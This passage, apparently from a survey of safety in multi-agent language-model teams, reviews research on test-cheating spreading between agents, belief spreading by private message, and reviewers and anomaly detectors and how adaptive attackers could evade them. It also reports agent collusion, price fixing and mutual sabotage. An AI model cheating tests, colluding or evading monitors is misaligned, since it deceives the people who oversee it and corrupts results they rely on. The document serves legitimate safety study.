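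The agents that copied a cheat had become compromised under the definition used for StarCraft teams, because they no longer followed the team's rules. In the first rounds, an automatic check and one sentence about that check were enough to cause this without an adversary.

### When bad behaviour grows and when it dies out

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models on programming tasks until the models learned to cheat by making a test program report success for wrong code. They then showed 14 different models ten submissions that one of the cheating models had written for other tasks. The table gives results for five of the 14. The last column covers only cases in which the first attempt failed and the model could try again after seeing the error.

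| Model that saw the cheats | Cheated at the first attempt | Cheated while retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.5 would have looked almost immune in a test that stopped at the first attempt. The companies also rank in nearly the reverse order from Vaid's study, where the OpenAI models copied and the Anthropic model didn't, so neither study supports a general ranking. Cheating also spread through plans. When the planner was a cheating model, an otherwise clean programmer cheated on up to 41% of problems, compared with almost none when the planner was clean.

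Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should spread along a chain of agents that learn from each other's accepted work. Let $k$ be the number of past submissions that each agent sees, $\theta_1$ the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and $u_0$ the chance that it solves the task when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the accepted work by about

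$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

With $k=5$ and $\theta_1=0.1$, cheating dies out on easy tasks that agents solve 80% of the time, since $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63. On hard tasks that they solve 30% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67 and cheating grows. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so the risk of cheating spreading is greatest where honest work rarely succeeds. In one set of chains on hard tasks, cheating did increase after the original cheater had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

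Beliefs can also spread between agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes teams of six coding agents, one of which was told to spread a belief by private message. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it argued for the belief in its own memory file. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, spread more readily than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy took hold in three of the models but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

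### Reviewers and warnings

A reviewer agent that reads messages before they reach the other agents does much the same job as Xue and colleagues' message filter but needs no special training. Huang and colleagues added one to a chain of programming agents and told every member to challenge the work it received. One faulty member had cut the chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back up to 75.0.

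The faulty member did not try to get past the reviewer, so we can infer little from the result about an attacker that knows about the reviewer. Some evidence suggests that such an attacker would do better. The false comments about fixed bugs fooled agents whose job was to look for bugs. Hu and colleagues found that most of their reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the tests. Reviewers that blocked almost every cheat also rejected some genuine solutions.

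A reviewer may also miss the author's mistakes because it would make them too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A reviewer from a different company should help only somewhat, because the best models make similar mistakes.

Review can also keep cheats out of the team's product without keeping them from other members. Vaid's reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where others could copy it. Deleting the code might work better, though nobody has tested that in this setting. When the record carried no labels, a warning from an honest member cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, so the timing of a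 warning matters. A hijacked member could presumably post false warnings just as easily.

### Changing who talks to whom

In LeBlanc and colleagues' theory of averaging, more links between honest agents make a network safer. For language-model teams, the evidence is mixed. Extra links let other members correct an error, as in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, but they also give bad behaviour more ways to spread. In the formula for $\mathcal{R}$, halving the number of submissions an agent sees halves the growth of cheating if nothing else changes.

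Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a team in which the first converted agent could message everyone with one in which it could message only one teammate. In the second team, beliefs rarely spread past that teammate. However, the wording of those beliefs came from a search run on the first team's layout, so an attacker who prepared for the restricted layout might do better. Vaid found more cheating in networks with random links than in clustered ones (34% versus 26%), but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

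A layout also depends on its most important positions, because an attacker who can choose which member to compromise will pick the one that assigns the work or the only link between two halves of the team. A sensible design might have several members do the same task without seeing each other's work, and only then pass their answers to a judge. This keeps the redundancy and limits how much members copy each other, but it can't stop instances of the same model from independently making the same mistake.

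### Looking for the odd one out

Detectors for language-model teams look for unusual members much as Kazari and colleagues' detectors do, but they examine text instead of actions. They treat the team as a graph whose points are members and whose links carry messages. *G-Safeguard* (2025) estimates after every round which agents an attack has reached, since one agent's misleading statements can corrupt others. It learns from labelled examples of attacked agents, which are hard to obtain for new attacks.

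Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, avoid the labels. Their detector turns each agent's message into a list of numbers and combines it with averages over its neighbours and the whole team, which gives a description $z_i$ of agent $i$. It learns from normal conversations, with random noise added to some messages to stand in for attacks. An agent's suspicion score in a team of $N$ is

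$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j),$$

where "sim" measures how alike two descriptions are. The system then cuts the links of the agents that stand out.

The detector works only while the compromised members are a minority. Suppose cheating has spread to nine of ten members, and the cheaters' descriptions have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with the honest member's. Each cheater's average similarity to the team is then 0.85 and the honest member's is 0.37, so the detector would cut off the honest one. After an outbreak like those in Vaid's teams, it would flag a lone agent that reported the faulty test.

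An adaptive attacker can also aim to write a lie that reads like everyone else's messages. Unlike random noise, a false number in an otherwise ordinary report changes the text very little. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that existing detectors of this kind give a yes-or-no verdict without reasons. That makes it hard for an operator to tell a liar from a member with unusual but true information.

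### Voting and Byzantine agreement

Language-model agents often can't agree even when all of them are honest, so agreement protocols may be harder to borrow than they seem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 15.8% for the smaller of the two models and 67.4% for the larger, so limited ability was part of the problem. Mentioning that hostile agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. Actual hostile agents, when added, mostly stalled the talks and rarely got a false value adopted.

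Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether an older remedy helps. Fifteen honest agents running on a small model played a similar game. With two hostile agents, well within the classic $3f+1$ bound, the honest agents agreed in only 1 run out of 10. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes that a suitable procedure exists but doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. When a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, much as W-MSR does, they agreed in all 10 runs. The filtering also worked when the program was set to handle more attackers than there were.

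The hostile agents didn't know about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas note that proposals within the honest range could evade it. For a task this simple, designers could also get the classic guarantee by having ordinary code handle the whole agreement and letting the models supply only their starting values.

Most useful answers, such as plans, aren't numbers and can't be averaged. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) has evaluator agents score every answer and combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores can't move this point far, but the method needs more than half the evaluators to be honest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method that weights answers by the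 confidence their senders report, because a dishonest agent can report any confidence. In its own method, the receiver estimates the confidence, and the network meets LeBlanc and colleagues' robustness conditions.

Like certified voting over messages, all these rules work only if the number of bad votes stays within a limit. Such a limit is hard to defend when the members are copies of one model. Li and Hai suggest measuring how often members err together and setting the number of required approvals accordingly. Their method reduced expected losses by 15.7% compared with majority voting, mostly because it took into account how much loss each of the two kinds of error causes. But it relies on past honest mistakes, and an attacker looks for inputs on which the members fail together more often than they have before.

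### From fragile teams to wider risks

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that groups of advanced AI systems pose distinct risks, which they sort into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Anthropic's experiments contain small examples of each. Agents that shared a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which 117 got through. Agents that set prices for competing sellers began fixing them almost immediately when they could talk privately, and still matched each other's prices when they couldn't. Three copies of a model that were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages took each other for saboteurs and retaliated with sabotage.

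No intruder had taken over any of these agents, and each was pursuing its assigned task. Their failures support the main argument for wider concern, that testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. Vaid draws the same conclusion from agents that seldom cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. Will Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, makes the same point using real events, including one in which a group of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. He argues that individual agents' safety often doesn't carry over to groups, and that bad behaviour may arise in many copies of an agent at once.

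The strength of this argument depends on how common such situations are outside the laboratory. Vaid's problems had no honest way to pass, and the three copies had goals that couldn't all be met. Simple measures also worked surprisingly well in several studies, and some newer models behaved much better. In the conflict over the program, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended. But Anthropic found that more capable models weren't always more cooperative, and some locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so it would be unwise to count on the next generation of models to fix this by itself.

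### What carries over from StarCraft

The StarCraft results are a poor guide to how much damage a bad member will do in a language-model team. A language-model team writing software can run tests, restore an earlier version or ask a person, which a StarCraft team can't do in the middle of a battle. Its members can also change their behaviour when someone warns them, whereas trained Marines have no way to take in a warning. But language-model agents can also start imitating the bad member, which the Marines never do.

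The attacks also differ. Lin and colleagues trained a hostile Stalker against the exact team it would face, while most of the liars and faulty members in language-model studies only followed a prompt, and few adapted to the defence. Low losses in these studies may therefore reflect weak attackers. The two-worlds argument fully applies here, because a team's good record against mild attacks doesn't show how it would do against stronger ones.

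Arguments that don't depend on how the members work still apply to teams of language-model agents. For example, it is impossible to tell a liar from an honest witness when both would send the same messages. These teams also still need a limit on the number of bad members, which is harder to ensure when one persuasive message or one accepted cheat can lead the other members to join in.
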